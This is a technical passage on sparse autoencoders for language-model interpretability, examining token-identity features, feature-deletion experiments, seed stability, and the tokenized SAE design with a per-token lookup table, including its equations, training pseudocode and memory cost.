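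Cho and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need dedicated features for very common words because it can rely on features that depend on context. This can't be the explanation in layer 0, where the activations contain no information about earlier tokens. For the same reason, an SAE at layer 0 can't learn separate features for "the" in mathematical text and "the" in cookery text.

The detection criteria are a more likely cause. The complete-word rule excludes punctuation and word endings, which include many of the most common tokens. The gap rule may also exclude common words, even if Neuronpedia's lists show distinct tokens rather than repeated occurrences of the same one. Common words tend to have several versions in the vocabulary with similar embeddings, such as " the", "The" and " The", so the second-highest activation would be close to the highest.

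We could test this explanation by computing the score $s_i$ for every feature in layer 0. For each range, we could then count the tokens that have at least one feature that fires at nearly all their occurrences and is silent on most other tokens. If the criteria are the cause, the top range should have many more such tokens than the other ranges.

In later layers, context could explain a shortage of features for the most common tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features in the same dictionary also fire on apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and "they'll" and the other in words like "don't" and "won't". These features, and the many for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found, suggest that training divides very common tokens among several context features.

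The imbalance argument predicts such splitting. Suppose that "the" occurs at 5% of positions and that 2% of its occurrences are in mathematical text. A feature that removes a squared error of 4 at those occurrences would reduce the average squared error per position by $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 4 = 0.004$. A perfect feature for a token that occurs once in 1,000 positions would achieve the same reduction if it also removed a squared error of 4 at each occurrence. For a very common token, even small differences between contexts can therefore justify a separate feature.

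Michaud and colleagues study an extreme form of this, in which a component varies continuously instead of having one fixed direction. When they trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added features, with each feature covering a shorter arc. In a simulation where the most common component behaved like this and its loss fell slowly enough, an SAE with 100 million features used most of them for that component, so it found only 3 million different components.

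It is unclear whether this happens in language models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the component early, and Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real activations. If common tokens behave like the circle, they could take up a large part of a dictionary without having a single token-identity feature.

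## Whether token-identity features waste space

Token features waste part of a dictionary only if something more useful would otherwise take their place. Dooms and Wilhelm began their project after browsing Neuronpedia and finding that the vast majority of features there responded to tokens and not to context. They didn't want such features to clutter a dictionary of limited size. Their complaint rests on three premises:

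1. A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and only a few of them can be active at once.
2. Anyone can read the current token off the input, so a feature that reports it tells us nothing new.
3. Without token-identity features, training would use the room for context features.

If the dictionary had room to spare, or if the freed places went to something equally dull, token-identity features would do little harm.

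### Would a wider dictionary be enough?

Dooms and Wilhelm raise the objection that an SAE with millions of features has enough to use some for tokens. They reply that hardly anyone has the computing power or storage for such SAEs, and that researchers are "still stuck at 25k" features.

Much wider SAEs are now public, with up to a million features in Google's Gemma Scope 2 release. But Ma and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features from that release for Gemma 3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which looks for the features that contribute to a model's answers, used an SAE of about that width for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* have 65,536 features, but the model's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the expansion factor is only 16. Three papers are a small sample, but they suggest that the reply still describes the SAEs people use, though not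 the full range now available.

These widths are small compared with the vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary has about two tokens per feature in Bloom's dictionaries, and Gemma 2's has about 16 tokens per feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features.

A wider dictionary doesn't immediately shift the balance towards context. In the GPT-2 series that Dooms and Wilhelm tested, features became more specific to single tokens as the dictionaries grew. Cho and colleagues found the same trend using a much stricter definition of a single-token feature. On GPT-2, an eightfold increase in width nearly doubled the share of these features, so their number rose about fifteenfold.

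This growth can't go on forever, because the vocabulary is finite. If each of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens had its own feature, those features would fill 5% of a dictionary with a million features. For Gemma 2, they would fill about a quarter. Context features can also gain from extra width in much smaller dictionaries. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features, about a quarter resembled token vectors. That leaves almost 37,000 others, about 1.5 times the total number of features in one of Bloom's standard dictionaries.

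How the extra width is used after that depends on feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as with Bricken and colleagues' hundred-odd features for "the". These are context features, so a dictionary full of them isn't wasting space on token identity, but they may be of little use to someone looking for features about deception or medical advice.

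Dooms and Wilhelm also cite a result about large dictionaries from the 2024 work on TopK SAEs, where the features fell into two loosely separated groups. About a quarter of the features lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and each fired on the equivalent of fewer than 100 different tokens. Features in the larger group sometimes fired on as many as 1,000. Dooms and Wilhelm took this as tentative evidence that a lookup table might help larger SAEs too. But it is weak evidence of crowding, because a feature that fires on only a few tokens may still depend on context. The smaller group also had about as many features per dimension as the larger one, so it wasn't taking up more than its share of the directions.

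Token-identity features take up space in the dictionary and also count toward the limit on how many features can be active at one position. That limit stays the same however wide the dictionary is, and every position has a current token. A single token-identity feature uses about 3% of a budget of 30 active features, and less than 1% of the 128 used in *Beyond Token Scale*. The share is higher if the SAE has to combine several features to represent a token, as it seems to do for rare ones. A wider dictionary can reduce the number of active features needed, because one feature for "'told' in a news report" can replace two, but then the token and its context are no longer in separate features.

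So the premise that token-identity features waste capacity is reasonable at the widths most researchers use, but it would be hard to defend on grounds of width with a million features and a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

### What happens when a token feature is deleted

The second premise is true of the person reading the text. It doesn't follow that the language model has no further use for the token. Cho and colleagues tested this by deleting single-token features from the model's activations. For a feature $i$ that fires with strength $z_i$ at some position, they subtract its contribution from the activation and let the rest of the model run:

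$$x' = x - z_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = y'(v_i) - y(v_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's decoder vector and $v_i$ is its token. The logit $y(v)$ is the score the model gives $v$ as the next token before converting scores to probabilities, and $y'(v)$ is the same score after the deletion. A negative $\Delta_i$ means the deletion made the token less likely.

Cho and colleagues picked the features by comparing decoder vectors with token embeddings, so that the same method would work for every family of SAEs. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over all the places where the feature fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, leaving out features that fired fewer than five times. For each feature, they also deleted five control features from the same SAE and measured their effect on the same token at the same positions. The controls were not single-token features, but their average strength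 was within a factor of two of the feature's own.

Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, deleting single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests. The BatchTopK SAEs come from the research community. The last column gives the share of features whose deletion hardly changed the token's rank, a measure discussed below.

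| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Layers that disturb a later layer | Rank hardly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
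| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

Most of the effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of a percent, while the change of −0.3744 in Llama lowers them by 31%. The averages are larger than the medians because a minority of features have much larger effects than the rest. Among the main categories, features for numbers had the largest effects, with an average change of −0.52, compared with −0.06 for ordinary nouns.

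Subtracting the control features had almost no effect, with medians between 0 and −0.0012. This makes the single-token features look special, but we would see the same result if the controls were inactive at many of those positions, since subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing.

Cho and colleagues' choice of logit also matters. A feature for "told" fires when the current token is "told", and the test then measures how likely the model is to produce "told" again as the next word, which hardly ever happens in English text. Deleting the feature could therefore lower this logit without making the model's predictions any worse, or it could ruin the prediction of " reporters" and " me" without the test detecting it. Measuring the rise in cross-entropy would better test whether the model needs the feature.

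Some of the drop also follows from how they selected the features. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so subtracting a decoder vector that points towards a token's embedding lowers that token's logit unless later layers compensate. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features with others whose decoder vectors were as similar as possible to the same embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But close matches were scarce, and in layer 1 of Llama, subtracting the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-token features. Similarity to the embedding may therefore explain a good part of the effect in that layer.

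### Early and late layers

Cho and colleagues report that deletions in late layers change the output directly, while deletions in early layers disturb the layers that follow. In Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in the logit was 13 to 30 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first, depending on the SAE family, and in Gemma 3 1B it was three to four times as large. This makes sense because the model has few layers left to restore a vector removed near the end.

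Llama doesn't follow the pattern of more damage at later layers. Its average drop was 1.83 at layer 1, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.0 through most of the middle layers, and had fallen to 0.28 by layer 29. The pattern therefore applies to the Gemma models, not to language models in general.

To measure disturbance, they applied the logit lens at every later layer and compared the token's score with and without the deletion. Early deletions caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance as late ones. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over those later layers, their number alone could account for most of the difference. Averaging the disturbance per later layer would show whether early deletions still have a larger effect.

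### Differences between SAE families

The families differ most in recovery, which Cho and colleagues measure by applying the logit lens at the layer where they made the deletion. A feature counts as recovered if its token's rank is at most twice what it was before the deletion, or is in the top five. In LlamaScope, 96% to 98% of features recover, compared with 62% to 71% in most of the GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries. Deletions also disturbed later layers when made at only about a third of the layers in LlamaScope, compared with almost all of them in the other two families.

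Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, because other features compensate for the missing one. The name "recovery" is slightly misleading, because it is measured at the same layer as the deletion, before the model could compensate for it. A high score means that the rest of the activation still points to the token, but the logit can still drop a lot. Llama has the highest recovery in the table and by far the largest median drop.

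Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same tokens in the Gemma models and found that deleting the BatchTopK feature did more damage than deleting the GemmaScope one, which uses JumpReLU. The activation function doesn't explain this difference between families, because when they compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the JumpReLU features did more damage. The remaining possible explanations are other parts of the training, such as the data and how the developers scaled the decoder vectors.

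In TopK SAEs at the same layer, deleting a single-token feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features, but only 0.036 with 100. In the JumpReLU SAEs, the drop stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity. The effect in TopK SAEs probably shrinks because a larger $k$ spreads the token's vector over several features, so each carries less of it. If so, raising $k$ frees less room for context than it seems to, since some of the additional active features represent the token.

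The deletions show that token directions in the activation affect what the model computes, though in most of these models only slightly for a typical feature. This isn't evidence that the dictionary has to learn a feature for each direction. The reconstruction of "told" has to contain the direction for "told", or the later layers receive something different from what they normally would. But the decoder adds the same vector whether it comes from a learned feature or a table entry for "told", so deleting the table entry would lower the logit in the same way.

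This equivalence holds for a feature that always fires at the same strength. The "Gate" feature, however, fires five times as strongly after "Golden". A fixed table entry cannot capture that difference, so the dictionary would still have to represent it.

Some analyses can exclude token-identity features without a separate filtering step. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scores features by comparing a normal input with an altered one, and a feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the two. A feature that fires equally strongly at every "told" would score zero wherever both inputs have "told" in the same place. It would still take up a place in the dictionary, but it wouldn't clutter the result.

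### What would take their place

The third premise is the hardest to check because it is about a dictionary that training didn't produce. If training fills places in order of how much error each feature removes, the freed places go to the features that remove the next most error. These could be topics, but they could also be bigrams or finer distinctions between uses of "the".

*Beyond Token Scale* sampled 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 and checked whether each one's strongest passages shared a concept. A feature passed if at least six of ten passages from different documents shared a concept and no rule about wording or punctuation was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% passed. The rest are not all token-identity features, because the test also rejects features for fixed phrases and features with no clear meaning.

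The same work trained another SAE of equal width on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. No single token can dominate such an average, and the share of features that passed rose to 34.8%. This partly supports the premise, since more of the dictionary went to concepts when individual tokens mattered less. But about two thirds of the features still failed, and the averages preserve plenty of surface detail. Averaging also changes much more than the weight of the current token, so the increase can't be used to estimate what a lookup table would achieve.

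A lookup table also takes up space, adding about 50,000 vectors for GPT-2. Dooms and Wilhelm accept that it would be fair to compare an SAE that has a table with an ordinary SAE of the same total size.

### Which features come back with another seed

Another way to look for waste is to retrain the same SAE from a different random start and see which features return. A feature that appears in every run presumably does something the SAE can't easily do another way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports this test for 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active. All used the same data in the same order. A feature counted as returning if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run.

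About 52% of features were stable (they returned in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). The unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one to make up for their weaker and less frequent firing.

The automated descriptions of the two groups also differ. Among the reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Typical unstable features fire on words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran".

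Token features don't all seem disposable, because features for whole words appear in both the stable and unstable groups. Features for "batch" and the surname "Gordon" are unstable, while features for "firm" and "lock" are stable and, judging by their descriptions, are also token-identity features or close to it. The stable group is also much larger, so the 11.3% of its features with "substring" in their descriptions come to about 740, compared with about 400 in the unstable group. Most of the features for pieces of words in these two groups therefore recur in nearly every run.

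The paper explains the unstable features geometrically. As a group, they occupy much the same subspace in every run, but each run divides it into different features. In terms of the savings from the previous section, these features would fill the last places in the dictionary, where many possible features reduce the loss by almost the same small amount. If so, making an ordinary SAE's dictionary slightly larger might mostly add features like "Tor" and "cran". A lookup table changes this because it covers rare word pieces as well as common words, provided they appear often enough in training for it to learn good entries.

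In the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features returned from one run to the next. Each token also has a consistent vector in a random network, and Heap and colleagues found many single-token features in such networks. The stability of "firm" and "lock" in the trained model therefore can't come only from each token having its own vector. One possible reason for the instability in the random model is that 16,384 features have to cover about 50,000 tokens, and without learned similarities between tokens there are many equally good ways to group them.

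### When a word looks like reasoning

Even if token features took up no useful space, they could still mislead people who search a dictionary for other kinds of features. A common way to find reasoning features is to compare activations on reasoning text with those on ordinary text and keep the features that differ most. Ma and colleagues used this method and then tested the features it found.

They compared ordinary text from the Pile with two collections of worked reasoning, one on difficult mathematics problems and one on general questions. They drew 1,000 texts from each of the three sources and cut them to 64 tokens. For each feature, they took its highest activation in every text, then divided the difference between the averages for reasoning text and ordinary text by the pooled standard deviation to get Cohen's $d$. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates. In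 their main experiments, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 depending on the model, layer and collection, so the candidates did separate reasoning text from ordinary text.

This selection probably favours token features. Because it uses the highest activation in a text, a feature for "wait" needs to fire only once to give the whole text a high value. If "wait" is common in worked solutions and rare on the web, the feature will rank high even if it doesn't respond to reasoning.

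Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each candidate's strongest tokens into ordinary text. Across the 22 combinations of model, layer and collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly. In the 14 combinations of the main experiments, an average of 74% did so, but only 44% showed the large effect required for the label "token-driven". The lowest figures are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics problems, where 45% responded at least weakly and 23% showed a large effect.

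These percentages cover only the candidates, which in most cases are 100 of 16,384 features, chosen for a property associated with certain words. They are therefore weak evidence of how many features in the whole dictionary respond to tokens. They are much more useful for judging the risk of naming a feature after the texts in which it fires.

The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's activation comes from its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, this share was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Partly for this reason, they chose middle-to-late layers as the most likely place to find features that track reasoning itself.

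They also examined 248 of the candidates that had not responded to inserted tokens. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexamples: ordinary text that should make the feature fire, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The model had up to ten attempts per feature. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of phrases like "We are given".

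This test is demanding because a few successful counterexamples count against a feature even if it is right most of the time. Running the test on features for an undisputed topic, such as DNA sequences, would show how often it rejects good features. Still, these 248 features are the ones that remained after the token-driven features were removed, and they are also relevant to the third premise. They depend on context, as the definition requires, but that context is mostly phrasing and style.

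## Adding a table of token vectors to the autoencoder

Dooms and Wilhelm presented their design, the tokenized SAE, at a workshop in 2024 and described it in a forum post and a 2025 preprint. The design adds a lookup table as a second source for the token's vector and leaves the rest of the autoencoder unchanged. The table works with any type of SAE, including ReLU and TopK.

### The equation

For an activation $x_t$ whose current token is $v_t$, a tokenized SAE computes

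$$z_t = \sigma\left( W_{\text{enc}}(x_t - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} \right)$$

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_t + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(v_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU, TopK or another activation function. The table $W_{\text{lookup}}$ has one row for each vocabulary item, which for GPT-2 small means 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and $W_{\text{lookup}}(v_t)$ is the row for the current token. Training adjusts the rows along with the other weights. Each layer needs its own table because the same token has a different vector there.

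The first equation is the ordinary encoder, so finding which features fire requires neither the table nor the token. The table is needed only to reconstruct an activation, for example to measure added cross-entropy. The code that puts the reconstruction back into the model then needs the tokens too. Dooms and Wilhelm call this the most cumbersome change, because existing tools such as TransformerLens have discarded the tokens by that point.

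Each row of the table behaves like a feature that fires at strength 1 on its own token and never on any other. It has no encoder vector because the token determines when it fires, and it isn't one of the $k$ active features that TopK selects.

In the earlier example, the activation of "told" in a news report was $(3, 1)$, and with $k = 1$ the SAE could only return $(3, 0)$. Suppose we give "told" a table row of $(3, 0)$ and change nothing else. The encoder still receives $(3, 1)$, TopK still selects the token feature, and the reconstruction becomes $(3, 0) + (3, 0) = (6, 0)$, much worse than before. Training can correct this by shrinking the token feature's encoder vector until TopK selects the news feature instead. Then $z = (0, 1)$, and the reconstruction is $(3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1)$, which is exact with one active feature. However, the encoder still receives the token component, so it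 has to be trained not to activate the token feature.

### One training step

SAE training usually collects activations from many texts in a buffer and shuffles them, since consecutive activations from one text are too similar to make a good batch. Most implementations discard the tokens at this stage. A tokenized SAE needs them, so its buffer stores each activation with its token. The extra memory is negligible, because a token is a single integer and an activation is 768 numbers.

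The following pseudocode uses the settings that Dooms and Wilhelm give for GPT-2 small, with a TopK SAE of 12,288 features.

```
BEFORE TRAINING
for each vocabulary item v:
    u[v] = activation at v when the model reads (marker, v)
    table[v] = alpha * u[v]
W_enc = (1 - alpha) * transpose(W_dec)

FILLING THE BUFFER
for each text of 256 tokens:
    run the language model
    for each position t:
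        store the pair (x[t], v[t])
shuffle the pairs, keeping each x with its v

ONE STEP
take 4,096 pairs (x, v) from the buffer
z     = TopK(W_enc (x - b_dec) + b_enc)
x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec + table[v]
loss  = average squared length of (x - x_hat)
compute the gradients of the loss
update W_enc, b_enc, W_dec, b_dec   (learning rate 0.0001)
update table                        (learning rate 0.01)
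```

The buffer holds about 128,000 activations, or roughly 500 texts. The label must be the token at the current position, not the next token, which is the label in language model training. A ReLU SAE would add its usual penalty on $z$ to the loss, but the penalty would not include the table. Dooms and Wilhelm use the Adam optimiser, gradually lower the learning rate over the run, and leave out the usual measures against dead features to keep the comparison with ordinary SAEs simple.

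### Where the rows start

The rows start as unigram activations scaled by a constant $\alpha$. Computing these activations requires running the model on only about 100,000 positions, from 50,257 two-token sequences, compared with a few hundred million positions for training.

Dooms and Wilhelm keep the beginning-of-sequence marker because models behave strangely without it. Models use it as an attention sink, a token that attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. The marker also keeps the token being looked up out of the first position, which has massive activations. Across several models, two-token sequences gave vectors much closer to the activations in running text than the token alone did, even when the first token was an arbitrary word. In the Gemma models, sequences with the marker gave the closest vectors.

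The token alone was a worse match than the marker followed by a single fixed word, the same one for every token. That sequence contains no information about the token, so its higher similarity must come from what all activations after the first position have in common. The choice also affected training in GPT-2, where tokenized SAEs that started from two-token sequences reached a lower reconstruction error than one that started from the token alone.

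Each row can also start from the token's average activation in a large body of text. Dooms and Wilhelm haven't rigorously compared this with starting from unigram activations, but they expect unigram activations to be less noisy. This is plausible for rare tokens, whose average would come from only a few passages. For common tokens, the average is probably better because it reflects the contexts in which the token occurs.

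### Dividing the token between table and dictionary

The encoder usually starts as the transpose of the decoder, so that the untrained SAE roughly returns its input. If the table also started with the full unigram activation, the token's vector would appear in the reconstruction twice. Dooms and Wilhelm avoid this by sharing it out:

$$W_{\text{lookup}}(v) = \alpha\, u(v) \qquad\qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1 - \alpha)\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

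Writing the activation as $x = u(v) + r$, where $r$ is the difference that context makes, and ignoring the biases and whatever sparsity removes, the first reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} \approx (1 - \alpha)\big(u(v) + r\big) + \alpha\, u(v) = u(v) + (1 - \alpha)\, r$$

The token's part of the reconstruction is correct from the start for any $\alpha$, but with a larger $\alpha$, less of the context is reconstructed at first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the example begins with a row of $(1.5, 0)$ for "told" and feature strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, and the reconstruction is $(3, 0.5)$ if both features are allowed to be active.

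Dooms and Wilhelm describe $\alpha$ as a guess at how large the token's part of the activation is. They expected the best value to depend on the model and the layer, but found that 0.5 worked well everywhere. The factor of $1 - \alpha$ could go on the decoder instead of the encoder, but some SAEs reset their decoder vectors to length one during training, which would undo the scaling.

To see how the division changes, they project each trained row onto its unigram activation and average over the vocabulary:

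$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v} \frac{W_{\text{lookup}}(v) \cdot u(v)}{\lVert u(v) \rVert_2^2}$$

The preprint defines the reference vector as the table at the start of training. That can't be quite right, because the formula would then give 1 at the start of training for any $\alpha$, when it should give $\alpha$. The forum post, like this report, uses the unscaled unigram activation as the reference vector, which gives the correct value.

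In GPT-2 small, $\hat{\alpha}$ ended at about 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.5 in the last ones. In Pythia 1.4B, it was about 0.45 in the middle layers and 0.4 in the later ones. We would expect this decrease if activations contain less of the token's own vector as depth increases. But the final value also depends on the starting value. In one case, a run that started at 0 rose to about 0.3, while a run that started at 0.3 rose to 0.5 and had a lower loss. If the runs behind the other figures started at 0.5, none of them moved by more than 0.1, so the figures may reflect the initialisation as much as the models.

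We can see why the start matters from the best possible row. For fixed features and biases, the row that minimises the squared error is the average of whatever they leave unexplained at that token's occurrences:

$$W_{\text{lookup}}^{*}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_t \;\middle|\; v_t = v \,\right]$$

If the dictionary already supplies half of the vector for "told", the best table row supplies only the other half. The vector can be divided between the table and the dictionary in many ways that reconstruct "told" itself equally well. Moving more of the vector into the table still benefits training because it reduces the number of active features. However, training has to change the features and the rows together to do this.

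A low $\hat{\alpha}$ doesn't show that the table has failed to supply the part of the activation specific to the token. A unigram activation also contains a part that all activations share, which the decoder bias can supply. Suppose the shared part has a length of 3 and the token-specific part a length of 0.5, at right angles to it. If the bias supplies all of the first and the table all of the second, $\hat{\alpha}$ is only 0.03, although a token feature would have nothing left to add. So an $\hat{\alpha}$ of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the table supplies only half of the token's vector, as in the earlier savings example, where a token feature was still worth more than a topic feature. Subtracting the average unigram activation before projecting would make $\hat{\alpha}$ easier to interpret.

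Training also changes the direction of the rows. They remain close to the unigram activations, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91, but are much better at identifying tokens in running text. When Dooms and Wilhelm looked for the row most similar to the last activation of a 128-token prompt, it belonged to the exact last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. Unigram activations did much worse, especially at layer 10. The formula for the best row suggests that this is because each row is fitted to the token's occurrences in real text, whereas a unigram activation comes from one unusual position.

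### Why the table needs a higher learning rate

Dooms and Wilhelm train the table at a learning rate of up to 0.01, 100 times the base rate used for the other weights. The table needs a higher rate because each row is rarely updated. They reason that a TopK SAE updates $k$ features at each position but only one row of the table, so they suggest multiplying the base rate by roughly $k$, or by $L_0$ in other designs, as a first guess.

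This estimate leaves out that the table and the dictionary have different sizes. On average, a feature is active at a share $k/n$ of positions, while a token occurs at a share $1/|V|$. The ratio is

$$\frac{k / n}{1 / |V|} = \frac{k\, |V|}{n} = \frac{30 \times 50{,}257}{12{,}288} \approx 123$$

for an SAE with 30 active features, which is close to the factor of 100 that worked. The match is partly luck, though. By the square-root rule that Vafaii and colleagues derived for a simplified Adam, a 123-fold difference in frequency should slow the rows down only about elevenfold.

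Differences in scale could account for much of the rest. The SAE multiplies a decoder vector by the feature's strength but adds a row of the table unscaled. A feature with a strength of 10 and a decoder vector of length 1 contributes as much to the reconstruction as a row of length 10. Adam moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the weight's size, so the row needs steps ten times as large to change by the same proportion. Dooms and Wilhelm offer other reasons for going beyond a factor of $k$: token vectors are more stable to train, the remaining features get more updates when some are dead, and tokens vary greatly in frequency.

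The last of these matters for individual rows. A token that makes up 5% of the text appears about 200 times in every batch of 4,096, while the average token appears once in twelve batches. A token that occurs once in 10 million positions appears only about 30 times in 300 million training tokens, so its row will barely change and its initial value is especially important. PyTorch, the software library they used, can also adjust each row's updates to its token's frequency, but they didn't try this.

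### How much memory the table takes

For GPT-2 small, the table contains

$$50{,}257 \times 768 = 38{,}597{,}376$$

numbers. The encoder and decoder of an SAE with 12,288 features contain

$$2 \times 12{,}288 \times 768 = 18{,}874{,}368$$

and the biases add only about 13,000. The table is therefore twice as large as the SAE it belongs to, and adding it triples the total to about 57.5 million. At four bytes per number, this comes to 230 megabytes per layer, or 2.8 gigabytes for twelve layers, in line with the 3 gigabytes that Dooms and Wilhelm report for a full set.

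The forum post says that the table triples the size of the SAE, but the preprint says that for common sizes the memory requirements double. Both are right for different dictionaries. Adding a table multiplies the size by

$$\frac{2nd + |V|\,d}{2nd} = 1 + \frac{|V|}{2n}$$

The table's size relative to the autoencoder depends only on the number of tokens per feature, because the dimension $d$ cancels out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Bloom's dictionaries as the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small. They have 24,576 features, and a table would double their size.

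| Vocabulary | Features | Size with a table, relative to the ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | 12,288 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | 24,576 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2, about 256,000 tokens | 16,384 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2, about 256,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 1.1 |

Dooms and Wilhelm don't consider memory a serious constraint, and they are right for GPT-2. But for a Gemma model with a dictionary of the usual width, the table would contain nearly 90% of the autoencoder's weights.

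### Subtracting the token before encoding

The decoder bias appears twice in an ordinary SAE. The encoder subtracts it from the activation, and the decoder adds it back. The tokenized SAE only adds its table. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that this gives the SAE an odd task, because it reads the whole activation but has to produce the activation minus the token's row. The commenter proposed treating the table like the bias:

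$$z_t = \sigma\left( W_{\text{enc}}\big(x_t - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{lookup}}(v_t)\big) + b_{\text{enc}} \right)$$

with the second equation unchanged. In the "told" example, the encoder would then receive $(0, 1)$ and report the news feature without having to learn to ignore anything.

One of the two authors replied that they had left the encoder alone because it might predict features better with the full information, but said the change was worth trying. The other said they had earlier trained SAEs with the unigram directions completely removed from the encoder. A feature for "Golden Gate Bridge" normally fires on each word of the name, given the words before it. Without the unigram directions, such features tended not to fire on those words, which made them harder to interpret.

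For example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the current token is "Gate", the second is 1 when the previous word was "Golden", and each is 0 otherwise. A feature for the phrase "Golden Gate" has an encoder vector of $(1, 1)$ and a bias of −1.5, so it fires only when both words are present.

| Text up to the current token | Activation | Strength | Activation without the token | Strength |
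|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate" | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| "the Gate" | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "Golden retriever" | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

After the subtraction, the feature no longer fires on "Golden Gate", because half of the evidence for it is gone. Raising the bias to −0.5 would make the feature fire on "Golden Gate" again, but also on "retriever", because the remaining activations are identical and no encoder could distinguish them.

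The proposed encoder can also be written as the ordinary one with an extra term:

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x_t - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\, W_{\text{lookup}}(v_t)$$

The last term gives each feature a different threshold for each token. The threshold rises most for tokens whose rows resemble the feature's encoder vector, which are often the tokens on which a phrase feature should fire.

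Real activations are less clear-cut than the example. By the middle layers, the model may have combined "Golden" and "Gate" into a direction for the bridge, which would remain after subtracting the vector for "Gate". The SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained may also have lost more information than the proposal would remove. If they removed a direction by deleting everything along it, the encoder also lost any contextual information in that direction, whereas the proposal subtracts only a fixed amount. Their observation is therefore a reason to be cautious about the proposal, but it does not test it.

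The better version depends on what the features are for. Subtraction suits features about context alone, such as one that fires equally on every token of HTML. An encoder that reads the full activation can still learn a feature for "<" in HTML or for a name, but it can also learn token features if the table leaves enough of the token's vector unexplained.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, tested a related design that does subtract first. It predicts each activation from an earlier layer instead of from the token. For two chosen layers, they fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ by linear regression on 500,000 tokens, and train the later layer's SAE on what the prediction misses:

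$$r_t = x_t^{\text{later}} - \left( A\, x_t^{\text{earlier}} + c \right)$$

To rebuild the later activation, they apply the same prediction to the reconstruction of the earlier one and add the SAE's output.

On four layers of Pythia 1.4B, these SAEs recovered 78% to 86% of the activations' variance, depending on $k$, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But their decoder vectors overlapped less, and a classifier that could use only five features identified topics and other labels more accurately, at 87.9% compared with 84.9% for the sparsest SAEs. The SAEs with the table usually did worse in a test that deletes features to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Poduval and colleagues suggest that these deletions also removed useful information.

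Subtracting a prediction before encoding can therefore produce features that are useful for at least some purposes. The result doesn't answer the "Golden Gate" question, because the earlier layer already contains context, which the subtraction removes along with the token. The tests also don't measure whether features fire on the words they describe.

### Smaller tables

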